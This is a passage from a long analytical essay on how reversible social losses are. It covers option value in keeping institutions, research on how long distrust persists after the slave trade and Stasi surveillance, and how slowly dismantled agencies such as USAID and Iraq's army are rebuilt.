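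In the laboratory example, the reply means comparing 2.4 with the net value of the best alternative use of the same money. If the vaccine factory's net value is higher than 2.4 and the government cannot afford both, the laboratory should close. This answers the objection, but option value is then no longer a general reason to keep things as they are, and the decision depends on estimates of p, the probability of need, and of R. Public agencies have poor estimates of both. Their budgets show the exact cost of upkeep every year but omit the cost of rebuilding until somebody has to pay it. A government that relies on the figures it happens to have will therefore close too much.

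Another argument for postponing repairs is that future generations will probably be richer and know more, so the relatively poor present should not pay for their problems. Sunstein, who takes this argument partly from the economist Thomas Schelling, gives it some weight but replies that waiting also reduces what later generations can do. Wealth helps more with some losses than with others. A richer country can build a better laboratory, but if the specialists have died, it may still have to wait years for new ones to learn the work.

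A short delay often sacrifices little and gives officials time to learn more. In a 1989 case about a federal project, Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, argued that harm can begin when officials make up their minds without an environmental assessment, because administrators are less likely to tear down a project that is nearly complete. Closing a laboratory becomes harder to reverse in the same way. After the redundancy letters have gone out and the best staff have accepted other jobs, a late report in favour of the laboratory changes little. At 8 per ten years, postponing the letters for six months gives up 0.4, which would be worthwhile if officials used the time to find out what R is.

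Flexibility is also risky, however, because a government that can close an agency at every budget can close it in any bad year. If there is a 10% chance each year that a minister looking for savings closes the laboratory, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, even if keeping it is always the right decision. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up flexibility in such cases "precommitment value", and compares it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A ten-year budget fixed by law would protect the laboratory in this way, but it would also keep the laboratory open if somebody invented a cheap test in the third year that any farmer could use.

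## Whether lost social trust returns within a lifetime

Distrust harms people every day, whereas a closed laboratory harms them only when an outbreak comes. A shopkeeper who expects strangers to cheat refuses them credit, and a tenant who expects the landlord to cheat pays for a lawyer. A human lifetime is therefore a reasonable recovery horizon for trust. Some researchers have reported gaps in trust that last a century or more after their cause has ended. If they are right, trust is among the hardest things for a society to get back, but critics think their statistics are unsound.

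### What the surveys measure

Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Surveys usually measure it with a single question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". Worldwide, about three people in ten choose the trusting answer.

Nunn and Wantchekon (2009), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, object that this question does not specify whom the respondent would trust, or to do what. They prefer the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries that asks separately about trust in relatives, neighbours, the local council, and people inside and outside the respondent's ethnic group. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "not at all" to "a lot".

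People may also answer survey questions about trust one way and behave another. When Edward Glaeser and colleagues tested about 200 Harvard undergraduates, the students' answers predicted whether they were trustworthy better than whether they trusted others. But when Ernst Fehr and colleagues tested 429 German adults, answers about strangers did match how much people trusted others in an experiment. A later study traced the difference to the samples. Students on the same course are so alike that they judge others by themselves, which people in a mixed population do less. National surveys therefore seem to be a fair, if rough, measure of trust.

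Researchers usually report effects on trust in standard deviations. As a rough guide, if 40% of people say that most others can be trusted, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would lower that share to about 30%.

### How distrust can outlive its cause

Inhabitants of Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still seem to cooperate more than other Italians do. To explain how such a difference could last more than 500 years, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2007), in *Social Capital as Good Culture*, modelled parents who teach their children how far to trust other people. In their model, parents tend to pass on beliefs that are too cautious. People who expect to be cheated avoid dealing with others, so they never have the experiences that would correct the belief.

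In an invented example, a farmer can sell to strangers on credit, gaining 10 if the stranger pays and losing 20 if not. The sale is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above two thirds, and the true chance is 80%. A farmer who starts out believing that 70% of strangers will pay makes some sales and learns that the true figure is higher. A farmer who believes that only 60% will pay makes no sales, so never learns the true figure and passes the same belief on to the children.

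Now suppose that during a war only half of all strangers pay. The trading farmers find this out and stop offering credit. When the war ends, 80% of strangers would pay again, but no farmer offers credit, so none of them finds out. This is hysteresis, and temporary insurance could reverse it. If the government insures farmers so that a bad debt costs them 5 instead of 20, credit is worthwhile for anyone who thinks that more than a third of strangers will pay. Farmers start selling on credit again, see that most people pay, and carry on after the insurance ends. Guiso and colleagues conclude that a temporary change in the rewards for trusting others can change trust permanently.

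The trap would be weaker in practice, because a few farmers would take the risk anyway and their neighbours would notice. It is most plausible where people can avoid strangers almost completely. Politics could also sustain it. In a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, people who learned little cooperation from their parents vote for weaker law enforcement, which leads to more cheating and gives the next generation good reason to be suspicious.

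Distrust may instead fade as each generation inherits only part of the gap in trust. If each inherits half of the previous generation's gap, an eighth remains after three generations, or roughly a lifetime. For a quarter to remain after five generations, each must inherit about 76% (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25).

| Share of the gap passed to each generation | Left after three generations | Left after five generations |
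|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 76% | 44% | 25% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |

For at least nine tenths of the trust gap to close within three generations, the share passed from each generation to the next must be below about 46%. That share covers everything that carries distrust forward, including schools, neighbours and courts as well as parents, so even a perfect measure of how closely children resemble their parents would not be enough to determine it.

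### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

Traders shipped slaves out of Africa between 1400 and 1900. At first most of the captives came from wars and raids, but later people increasingly sold those they knew. In the 1840s the linguist Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Freetown, Sierra Leone. About 40% had been kidnapped, 24% captured in war and 16% enslaved through a court, while relatives or friends had sold or tricked 19%. People facing this risk had good reason to be wary even of their families. The Fon of Benin still describe a deceitful person with a saying that translates as "This person will sell you and enjoy it".

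Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) tested whether this wariness survives. They used 2005 Afrobarometer survey responses from about 20,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, and estimated how many slaves traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups from records of the origins of some 100,000 slaves. They then compared people in the same country with similar schooling, work and living conditions. Trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of slaves taken from a person's ethnic group, relative to its land area. The effect was largest for trust in neighbours, though the slave trade accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people in that measure.

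Groups that already distrusted one another might have sold more people, so distrust may have been a cause of the trade. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance of each group's homeland from the coast to predict how many people it lost to the slave trade. Africans south of the Sahara had little overseas trade before the slave ships came, so distance from the sea should have affected trust only through the slave trade. The results were similar. In Europe and Asia, where there was no such trade, people near the coast were no less trusting than people inland.

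Nunn and Wantchekon separated inherited beliefs from the effects of bad local institutions by studying Africans who live far from their ancestors' homeland, since families that move keep their beliefs but leave their old courts and councils behind. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much for trust as the history of the place where the person lived. Better institutions could still repair more than a third of the damage, because in the model of Guiso and colleagues a better court would encourage people to deal with strangers, which would correct their beliefs.

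Nunn and Wantchekon do not claim the mistrust is permanent. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and had been over for only about a century, so its effects may still be fading. For comparison, they cite a study of German attitudes to the welfare state, which estimated that the differences between East and West Germans created by 45 years of division would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

About four generations have passed since the slave trade ended. If each had passed on only half of the gap in trust, a sixteenth would remain, so today's estimated gap of 0.16 standard deviations would imply an original gap of about 2.6, which is implausibly large. If each had passed on 76%, the original gap would have been about 0.5. So either each generation passes on much more than half of its distrust, or something other than the slave trade accounts for part of the estimate.

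### Stasi informers and the East–West gap

The East German case is much more recent, so researchers can study people who lived through it. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on ordinary citizens to inform on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s these informers made up about 1% of the population. The communist government collapsed in 1989, and the country reunited with West Germany a year later.

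*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether people from heavily watched East German counties trusted others less after reunification. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. The paper therefore compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Each of the 15 district Stasi offices ran its own surveillance, while the central government decided almost everything else, so these counties had the same laws but could have very different numbers of informers. The paper also predicts each county's informer numbers from the average in the rest of its district, so that local discontent could not drive the result.

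In East German counties where the density of Stasi informers was one standard deviation higher (more than a third of the average), trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower after reunification. Monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The effects on trust and civic life appeared before the economic ones, which fits the idea that distrust caused part of the economic loss. All the counties compared were under surveillance, so the comparison misses any harm the Stasi did equally everywhere.

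Heineck and Süssmuth (2010), in *A Different Look at Lenin's Legacy*, used a large German household survey that followed the same people over time. Almost 20 years after reunification, East Germans still trusted others less than West Germans did, and the gap was closing very slowly or not at all. They were also less likely to think others fair or helpful, though this result was less robust. East Germans had been more willing to take risks at first, but that difference had disappeared by then. The gap in trust is therefore harder to explain by saying that all attitudes change slowly.

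*The Long-Lasting Effects of Communism on Trust* (Varela dos Santos, March 2026), a master's dissertation, extends the data to 2023. It estimates that people who had lived in East Germany were about 0.2 standard deviations less willing to take risks in trusting others, and scored about 0.3 lower on an index of trust. The effects were largest and most consistent among people who experienced the regime in early adolescence. The gap was smaller among those who later moved west, though trusting people may also be more likely to move. It extended to people born after 1989, mainly through their mothers. A dissertation has had less scrutiny than a journal article, but the main result agrees with the earlier panel study.

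If adolescence is what most shapes people's trust, the trust gap will last a long time even if parents pass none of their distrust on to their children. Someone who was 13 when the Berlin Wall fell will turn 80 in 2056.

But communism may not explain the whole gap. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and they may have differed from those who stayed. Varela dos Santos tested for this and found similar results. Mass unemployment in the East after reunification also gave people there new reasons to feel that others had let them down. If unemployment caused some of the distrust, that part would not be hysteresis, because its cause began as communism ended.

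### What neighbouring places do to the statistics

Nunn and Wantchekon's paper is a persistence study, meaning research that links a place's outcomes today to events there generations or centuries ago. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2025) re-examined 30 such studies from leading journals, including Nunn and Wantchekon's. They suspected that these studies reported strong results too often for all of them to be genuine.

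Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people from 100 families, and everyone in a family holds the same opinion. The pollster has collected only 100 independent opinions. Nearby towns are a little like these families because they share soil, weather, markets and dialect, a resemblance statisticians call spatial correlation. A researcher who treats each town as independent evidence will be far too confident in the results.

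Conley and Kelly simulated 250 towns, giving each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome" that were unrelated to each other but similar among nearby towns. They measured the link between the two with the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its uncertainty. A t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction should occur by chance about 5% of the time, but it occurred in 38% of their simulations, and one beyond 4 occurred in 8%. With correlation this strong between nearby towns, the average of 250 towns is about as uncertain as the average of 12 independent ones.

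Broad geographic trends can also create misleading correlations. In Italy, olive trees become more common and incomes fall towards the south, so a regression that ignored this trend would make olive trees appear to cause poverty. When Conley and Kelly added simple controls for such trends, about a third of the 30 results stopped being statistically significant.

Conley and Kelly's full method fits a smooth surface to the map and tests whether the historical variable explains anything that the surface does not. It then groups the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and estimates the uncertainty from differences between blocks. With four blocks, a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Conley and Kelly checked the method by replacing the real historical variable with random noise that had a similar spatial pattern. A sound method should find an "effect"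 of the noise about 5% of the time, and theirs came close. The typical original study's method found one 27% of the time.

Only 2 of the 30 studies remained significant at 5%. One concerns the Spanish Inquisition and modern incomes. The other concerns the link between trust and how often tricksters are punished in a society's folk tales.

Nunn and Wantchekon's result held up under the simple trend controls but not under the full method, which gave a p-value of 0.58. This means that an estimate at least as large would appear more than half of the time even if the slave trade had no effect on trust. Nunn and Wantchekon had corrected for spatial correlation with a technique that Conley published in 1999, but the new simulations show that such corrections still give too many false positives when the correlation extends over long distances. Conley and Kelly also added separate controls for the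 Fon, Yoruba and Ibo regions. Slavers took enormous numbers of people from that stretch of coast, so these controls may have removed some of the real effect along with the spurious part.

Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. They write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". A method that relies on four blocks will miss many real effects, especially small ones. Their result removes most of the statistical evidence that mistrust lasted a century after the slave trade, but it does not provide evidence that trust recovered.

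Other critics raise objections that better statistics would not answer. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, complain that persistence studies are often vague about mechanisms, skip the history between the two dates they compare, and ignore cases in which institutions changed. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) separates the questions of whether differences last across generations, whether a historical event caused them, and whether culture passed them on. Local conditions may matter too. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen find that the slave trade's effect on trust comes mostly from areas that suit the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among people and cattle. The trade may have done more damage there, or those places may differ in some other way.

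The German studies were not among the 30, and this criticism applies to some of them more than others. Lichter and colleagues compared neighboring counties, so a broad trend across the country is unlikely to explain their result. But with 15 districts, they had at most 15 separate surveillance policies to compare. The criticism applies more strongly to the East–West gap, because any other difference between the two regions could contribute to it.

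### Countries where trust has risen

Trust rose substantially in Denmark within one generation, so it is not a fixed inheritance. *And mistrust take the hindmost* (Frederiksen, 2014) reports that generalised trust there rose by 50% between 1981 and 2008, while in most countries it was stable or falling. Since about half of Danes trusted others at the start, that is a gain of roughly 25 percentage points, probably larger than the East–West gap in Germany. Inequality and ethnic diversity also increased in Denmark over this period, although many researchers expect both to reduce trust.

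*Danish Exceptionalism* (Sønderskov and Dinesen, 2014) used the rise in Danish trust from 1979 to ask whether Nordic trust is an old cultural trait or a product of recent experience. It attributes part of the increase to better education and to more trusting generations replacing less trusting ones, and part to improvements in state institutions and in people's trust in them. The usual explanation for the link with institutions is that people judge strangers partly by their dealings with police officers and other officials. If officials are fair and cheats are usually punished, trusting a stranger seems safer. These are associations within one country, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison of Stasi districts.

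Denmark had suffered no collapse of trust, so its experience shows that trust can grow quickly but not that a damaged society can regain it. West Germany is a closer match, because polls there recorded a large rise in trust between the late 1940s and the 1970s, after a dictatorship that had encouraged people to denounce one another. The rise coincided with fast economic growth and a stable democracy, and no one can separate their effects.

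This rise also suggests another explanation for the East–West gap. East Germans may have lost trust under communism, or they may have kept the low trust of the post-war years while West Germans gained it. Nobody ran comparable surveys in East Germany in the 1950s, so the baseline is unknown. If the second account is right, closing the gap would take decades of the conditions that the West had, rather than the removal of a harm.

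### Decades or centuries

The evidence that damaged trust stays low for decades is fairly good. Several studies of the same survey found the East–West gap in answers collected between 2003 and 2023, and the comparison of Stasi districts supports surveillance as one of its causes. The evidence that trust stays low for centuries is poor, because it comes mostly from comparisons between regions, where a real legacy can look the same as an accident of geography. Even the original estimate of the slave trade's effect was small compared with other influences on trust.

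A society that loses trust has a real chance of regaining it within a lifetime, but many of the people who lived through the loss will not see the full recovery. If a lifetime is 80 years, East Germany would have from 1989 until 2069 to recover, and by then most people who were adults under communism will have died. By Pols and Romijn's definition, the loss could be irreversible for them but not for their grandchildren.

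All of these recoveries started after the cause of the distrust had gone, once the Stasi had closed or the slave ships had stopped. If the cause continued, recovery would start later or not at all. This could happen if a steady flow of AI-generated fakes kept giving people reasons to doubt what they saw and heard. In the example of the farmers, insurance works only because 80% of strangers actually pay. If the true figure stayed at 50%, farmers who started selling again would find their suspicions confirmed.

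## How long dismantled public institutions take to rebuild

A law and a budget can reopen a dismantled public institution, but they bring back only part of it, and the rest can take many years to rebuild. Public institutions should still be among the easier losses to repair, because a government can order an agency to reopen, whereas it has no such direct way to restore trust between strangers.

### What an institution holds besides its budget

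The US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed most American foreign aid until 2025, when President Trump's administration dismantled it and moved the surviving programmes to the State Department. The move showed that an aid agency depends on several things its budget does not directly buy.

The most obvious loss is staff. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), USAID had about 16,000 people in 2024, fewer than 5,000 of them career officers. Many of the others were contractors, whom official headcounts usually leave out. A successor agency with 5,000 officials might therefore look fully staffed even though it had less than a third of the old workforce.

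An agency also has routines that its successor may not know. USAID sometimes paid aid money directly to foreign governments under a type of agreement unfamiliar to State Department staff, according to the department's inspector general in *Evaluation of the Department of State’s Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026). Five of the 16 offices that answered the inspector general's questions had never managed foreign aid before. The contracts and grants also referred to USAID's own rulebook, so their terms had to be rewritten. Formal guidance on how to do this came out in December 2025, more than five months after the transfer, and set a deadline of 30 January 2026. By then, more than 40% of the awards had expired.

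Records survive a closure better than routines do. The State Department built StateInsight, an AI-driven tool that draws on the old USAID databases, but in September 2025 no office was responsible for 113 of the awards, worth about $907 million. Vehicles, equipment and other property are harder to keep track of. The USAID inspector general's *Key Observations* reports that the agency and its partners had generally disposed of such assets as intended, but with few staff, unclear guidance and incomplete inventories.

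USAID also relied on partner firms and charities for much of its work on the ground. As many as 280,000 people working for the agency under contract lost their jobs, according to Charles Kenny and Erin Collinson of the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They add in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (2026) that the government then fell behind on payments to the partners it had kept. A charity that has closed its clinics and waited months to be paid has reason to ask for better terms next time, or not to bid at all.

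Recruits also have to believe that the job will last. Foreign service officers move their families from country to country, which often harms a partner's career. According to The Foreign Service Journal, 48% of USAID's foreign service officers had a partner who also lost a job when the agency closed, because many partners worked for the agency too or held posts tied to the officer's diplomatic status. People considering a job at a new aid agency will know about these losses.

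### Why closing is faster than rebuilding

A government can close an agency faster than it can rebuild one. The Trump administration paused foreign aid in January 2025 and announced seven weeks later that it was ending about 83% of USAID's awards. Officials could cancel thousands of awards and send thousands of notices at the same time because none had to wait for another. Rebuilding has to happen in order. Legislators vote the money, managers write job descriptions, applicants pass exams and security checks, and then experienced staff train the new hires.

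The time it takes to train staff can limit how fast an institution is rebuilt. USAID's humanitarian bureau, which ran disaster relief, went from 1,000 staff to roughly 50 (Miolene 2025, *State Department scrambles to rebuild foreign aid workforce*). Suppose those 50 had to rebuild the bureau alone, each could train one recruit at a time, and training took two years. The bureau would double in size every two years and reach 1,000 staff after about nine years, however much money it had. If 400 former staff returned at the start and also trained recruits, it would take a little over two years.

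This calculation assumes that nobody leaves. The table shows what happens when some staff leave every year.

| Staff leaving each year | Years to reach 1,000, starting with 50 | Years to reach 1,000, starting with 450 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 12 | 3 |
| 20% | 24 | 6 |

A real agency would be less isolated. It could borrow officials from other departments or hire people who had done similar work for the United Nations. A good teacher can also train several recruits at once. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why it matters greatly whether former staff return and whether new staff expect the agency to survive. If fear of another closure raised yearly departures from 10% to 20%, rebuilding would take about twice as long.

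### Where the estimates of decades and centuries come from

Researchers have few direct measurements of how quickly state capability returns after it is lost. The best-known figures describe weak states that are still building that capability.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps?*, wanted to know how fast such states were improving, although most countries have no long historical record of how well their governments worked. They compare the problem to walking into a forest. A visitor who knows a tree's height and age also knows its average rate of growth, because every tree starts at zero. They took four international ratings of government performance and rescaled each so that the worst country scored 1 and the best scored 10. Somalia was at or near the bottom on each, and Singapore at or near the top. They then assumed that every country had been as weak at independence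 as Somalia was in 2008:

yearly gain = (score now − Somalia's score) ÷ years since independence

years to reach Singapore = (Singapore's score − score now) ÷ yearly gain

In one worked example, Haiti had gained 2.4 points in the 204 years since independence and was 7.6 points short of Singapore. At the same pace, it would need more than 600 years to close the gap. The average for the 15 weakest states was between 325 and about 1,200 years, depending on the rating used.

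Pritchett and colleagues call this "just illustrative arithmetic" and point out an odd result. The Republic of Congo scored slightly lower than Haiti on government effectiveness but would apparently need only about 160 years to catch up with Singapore. This is because Congo became independent in 1960 and Haiti in 1804, so by this method Congo made about the same progress in much less time. The ratings are also subjective, and nobody knows whether moving from 2 to 3 is as hard as moving from 6 to 7.

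*Fragile States* (Pritchett and de Weijer, 2010), a background paper for the World Bank, set a more modest target and considered several rates of improvement. The average fragile state scored 1 on a 0-to-4 rating of bureaucratic quality, and the target was 2.5, roughly the level of Kenya or Malawi.

| Assumed pace of improvement | Years to get from 1 to 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Fragile states' own record, 1985 to 2009 | Never, because they were getting worse |
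| One point in 50 years since independence | 75 |
| Average of all other countries | 116 |
| Average of the 20 fastest improvers | 20 |
| Guyana, the fastest to pass the target | 12 |

The World Bank concluded from these estimates in 2011 that even the fastest reformers had taken 15 to 30 years to get from institutions like Haiti's to institutions like Ghana's. That range comes from countries that succeeded, so it is closer to a minimum than to an average. Anyone who plans to build a working civil service in three or five years is counting on doing something that almost no country has done.

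### Building a first institution and rebuilding a lost one

These figures are a poor guide to how long a lost institution takes to rebuild. Unlike a country that never had a good tax office and must find out what works, a country that had one ten years ago still has people who ran it, citizens who remember paying their taxes there, and probably the law that set it up.

The method also cannot detect a recovery, because it draws a straight line from independence to the present. A country whose civil service collapsed and recovered within ten years can look the same as one that improved steadily for a century. In one of the ratings that Pritchett and de Weijer used, the fastest improver was Iraq, which was recovering from a collapse. Its score for regulatory quality rose from −2.94 in 1996 to −1.09 in 2008, on a scale that normally runs from −2.5 to 2.5. At Iraq's pace, the average fragile state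 would have passed the target in ten years, compared with 25 at the pace of Romania, the fastest country that actually passed it. Pritchett and de Weijer describe Iraq's progress as a recovery "from a disastrous level to a very bad level". Iraq was also under international sanctions in 1996, so some of the rise may reflect the end of bad rules rather than a greater ability to apply good ones.

In some respects, rebuilding an institution may be harder than building it the first time. Whoever closed it may still be in power, other bodies may have taken over its budget and its best people, and potential recruits have seen what happened to the previous staff.

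An organisation can copy the outward form of a successful one without doing its work, which Pritchett calls isomorphic mimicry. In 1996 a survey of rural government schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. From 2001 the national government spent heavily on buildings, teacher hiring and training, and enrolment rose, but a repeat survey in 2008 again found 48% of teachers absent. A rebuilt agency could likewise recover its name, offices and headcount long before it could do its old job.

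The other idea is premature load bearing, in which a government gives a new or weakened organisation its full range of tasks at once. The organisation can collapse because its staff have no time to learn the work, much as an injured athlete who runs too soon can make the injury worse.

### The American cuts of 2025

The US government offers a test of rebuilding in a rich country with well-established institutions. The federal civilian workforce shrank by 10.3% in 2025, a net loss of nearly 238,000 people (DeSilver, 2026, *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office*). USAID went from 4,895 employees to 370, a fall of 92%, and the Education Department lost 43% of its staff. The USAID figures cover only employees in the federal personnel records. Kenny and Collinson use a broader figure of 10,000 staff and report that about 700 of them moved to the State Department. USAID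 therefore lost more than nine tenths of its staff on either count, but some of its knowledge stayed in the government.

The State Department took over 1,504 awards, to which the government had committed $51.5 billion, and authorised 838 new posts to manage them. Its Africa bureau asked for 732 posts to handle 367 awards and got 232. Kenny and Collinson cite an estimate that each contracting officer was responsible for about $260 million of awards, compared with $65 million at USAID in 2022. This is close to what Pritchett and de Weijer mean by premature load bearing. In May 2025, before the transfer, the department's inspector general recommended that it assess its capacity and draw up a workforce plan, which it had not fully done by July 2026.

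Rehiring began while the dismissals were still going on. The State Department laid off about 1,300 of its own staff in July 2025, including nearly 250 foreign service officers. By September it was bringing in a new entry-level class, which a spokesperson described to Government Executive (2025) as standard practice. In December, longtime USAID contractors advertised aid jobs much like the ones the agency had cut. "Oh look the job I was RIFed from," one former employee wrote under an advertisement, referring to a "reduction in force", the federal term for a layoff.

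By October 2026 the State Department was recruiting people with aid experience for mid-career jobs. AFSA, the diplomats' union, complained in *State Department's Lateral Entry Recruitment Program Exposes the Absurdity and Waste* that USAID officers who applied would have to pass the foreign service entrance exam. Heckman (2026), in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*, reported that staff the department had laid off in 2025 were having little success in the hiring process. Meanwhile, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Cut first, measure later* that the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks, a rate of about $83 million a year, on paid leave for people who had received layoff notices the year before. Members of Congress have proposed bills to let dismissed officers return without the exam and to give laid-off staff priority in hiring,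 according to The Foreign Service Journal.

Foreign aid spending has recovered further than the capacity to start new projects. By the end of March 2026, spending was running at 72% of its level two years earlier. But the administration made only 518 new awards in its first 17 months, about 30 a month, compared with about 217 a month in the last year of the previous administration. The administration wanted less aid of many kinds, so an unknown part of this fall reflects a choice rather than a loss of capacity.

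The administration also rejects the former USAID as the baseline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the reorganisation as draining a "bloated, bureaucratic swamp", and in that view a smaller aid programme inside the State Department is an improvement. The result looks worse by the standard of functional equivalence, because the inspector general's report and the rehiring suggest that by the autumn of 2026 the department could not yet do the work it had chosen to keep as well as USAID had. USAID still exists in law, and several court cases over its closure are unresolved, but Kenny and Collinson think it is unlikely to return in a similar form.

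Other parts of the government reversed some cuts much faster. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, dismissed several hundred recently hired staff and withdrew most of the dismissals within days. Managers had trouble reaching some of the staff, who had already lost their work email accounts. Reversing the cuts took longer and cost more at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (Newhouse, 2026), which reports on an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, describes how the institute rehired researchers and restored contracts after a rushed effort to shrink, in a cycle of reversals that affected millions of dollars of public money.

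Most of the posts vacated under the US government's deferred resignation programmes, which paid staff to leave, have stayed empty. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an analysis that found agencies had refilled about 20,600 of these posts. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, disputed the findings and said that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced. If both figures are right, nearly 140,000 people left this way. Headcounts don't show whether the empty posts were unneeded or their work is going undone. Replacements were often more junior than the people they replaced, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*, so refilling a post may not have restored the old ability. In *Staffing cuts are leaving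 federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026), experts on the agencies that run the census and compile employment figures say that replacing the lost expertise will take time.

The cuts will also have a delayed effect, because they fell heavily on newcomers. The number of federal workers with less than two years of service fell by about 160,000 in 2025, from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3%. These workers would have become the experienced specialists of the late 2030s. In January 2026 only 7.9% of federal employees were under 30, compared with 19.4% of the American labour force in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. A future government can hire more young people, but they will need years of practice to become as experienced.

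### Iraq's army and civil service after 2003

Iraq lost much more of its state at once. In May 2003, weeks after American-led forces took Baghdad, the occupation authority under the American diplomat Paul Bremer issued two orders. The first removed senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs run from about 20,000 to 100,000, including many teachers. The second dissolved the armed forces and the defence ministry, which left some 400,000 soldiers without work.

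The Coalition Provisional Authority could probably have recalled at least some units of the Iraqi army after removing their commanders. Thousands of soldiers turned up in Baghdad to protest over their lost pay, and within weeks the authority agreed to pay them a monthly stipend. Bremer's defenders argue that there was no army left to dissolve, because the conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. They add that recalling Saddam Hussein's officers would have alarmed the Shia and Kurds whom the army had attacked.

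Recruitment for a new army began almost immediately, in the summer of 2003, and over the next decade the United States spent more than $20 billion on training and equipping Iraqi forces. This produced a large modern army on paper. In June 2014 a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, within a week, as whole divisions collapsed. Later that year the prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an inquiry had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers", who drew pay without serving. The army was a clear case of isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution has the outward form of a working one but not its abilities.

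A small counter-terrorism force did much better than the rest of the new forces. American special forces began selecting and training it in the first year of the occupation and worked alongside it for years. It held together in 2014 and led the fighting that recovered Mosul in 2017, which suggests that a capable unit can be built in about a decade if it starts small and its trainers stay. But it also suffered heavy losses because commanders used it for tasks that the regular army should have done.

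The civil service also had form without function. The occupation authority set up commissions on subjects from tourism to the environment while the ordinary ministries struggled. According to Pritchett and colleagues, Iraq scored 3.0 out of 10 for government effectiveness in 2008. At its average rate of improvement since independence in 1932, it would need 271 years to match Singapore, or 950 years on a different rating. Neither figure is a useful forecast, because a straight line from 1932 to 2008 leaves out both the rise that made Iraq's hospitals and schools among the best in the region in the 1970s and the decline that followed.

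The 2003 orders were only one cause of what followed in Iraq. Two wars and 13 years of sanctions had already weakened the state, and later governments gave army commands to political allies and tolerated corruption. Recalling the old army might have worked better at first, but that army might have decayed for the same reasons.

### What separates fast restoration from slow

Repair is easiest while the former staff are still available. The nuclear agency could reverse its dismissals within days because the people had not yet found other jobs. After two years many will have new careers, and after 20 years many will have retired, which is why the planned forensic service in England and Wales cannot simply rehire the old service's staff. In the training example, a humanitarian bureau that rehires 400 former staff saves about seven years, assuming that nobody leaves. Former staff must also be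 allowed to return. An exam designed for newcomers can shut out people who did the job for a decade, and Iraq barred many former officials until a 2008 law allowed some of them back.

An early start does not help much if the new organisation lacks experienced people or takes on its full workload too soon. Iraq began recruiting a new army within months of the old one's dissolution, but the new army collapsed 11 years later.

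A law that still stands also helps by giving courts, unions and legislators something to enforce. A lawsuit paused the layoffs of foreign service officers at the State Department. In September 2026 the administration rescinded its policy of mass layoffs during government shutdowns as part of a settlement with unions (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*). Congress has also continued to fund foreign aid, so a rebuilt agency would have money to spend. But a law cannot make anyone want the institution back. The Office of Technology Assessment is still closed, even though it has kept its founding statute.

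How quickly an institution is rebuilt seems to depend most on whether the people in charge soon feel the loss themselves. The administration that dismissed the nuclear staff wanted them back because a mistake with nuclear weapons would have been its own problem. By contrast, the people USAID fed and vaccinated live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. An elected government that closes a body to escape its scrutiny has even less reason to reopen it. In such cases, repair usually has to wait for a change of government.

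For USAID, the earliest such change would come in January 2029, four years after the closure began. If a new president wanted a full aid agency again, many former officers would still be of working age, the databases would probably survive, and other rich countries would still have aid agencies to learn from. Under the assumptions of the training example, with 10% of staff leaving each year, the humanitarian bureau would regain its old size in 2032 if 400 people came back and in about 2041 if only the 50 remained. Either date is well within a lifetime. But the bureau responded to famines and earthquakes as they happened, so rebuilding it could not undo the loss for people caught in a disaster before then.

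## Whether lost skills and supply chains can be recovered

A future government could still hire USAID's former officers because the agency closed only recently. Other skills have gone unused for decades, and some were spread across a chain of firms rather than held in a single office. Over the past 25 years, governments and companies have spent heavily to bring several of these back, so there is a record of how long recovery takes once it is funded.

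### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A beginner who follows the quantities and times in a bread recipe may still not know when to stop kneading. The missing part is tacit knowledge, like the forensic scientists' sense of where to look for blood. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols".

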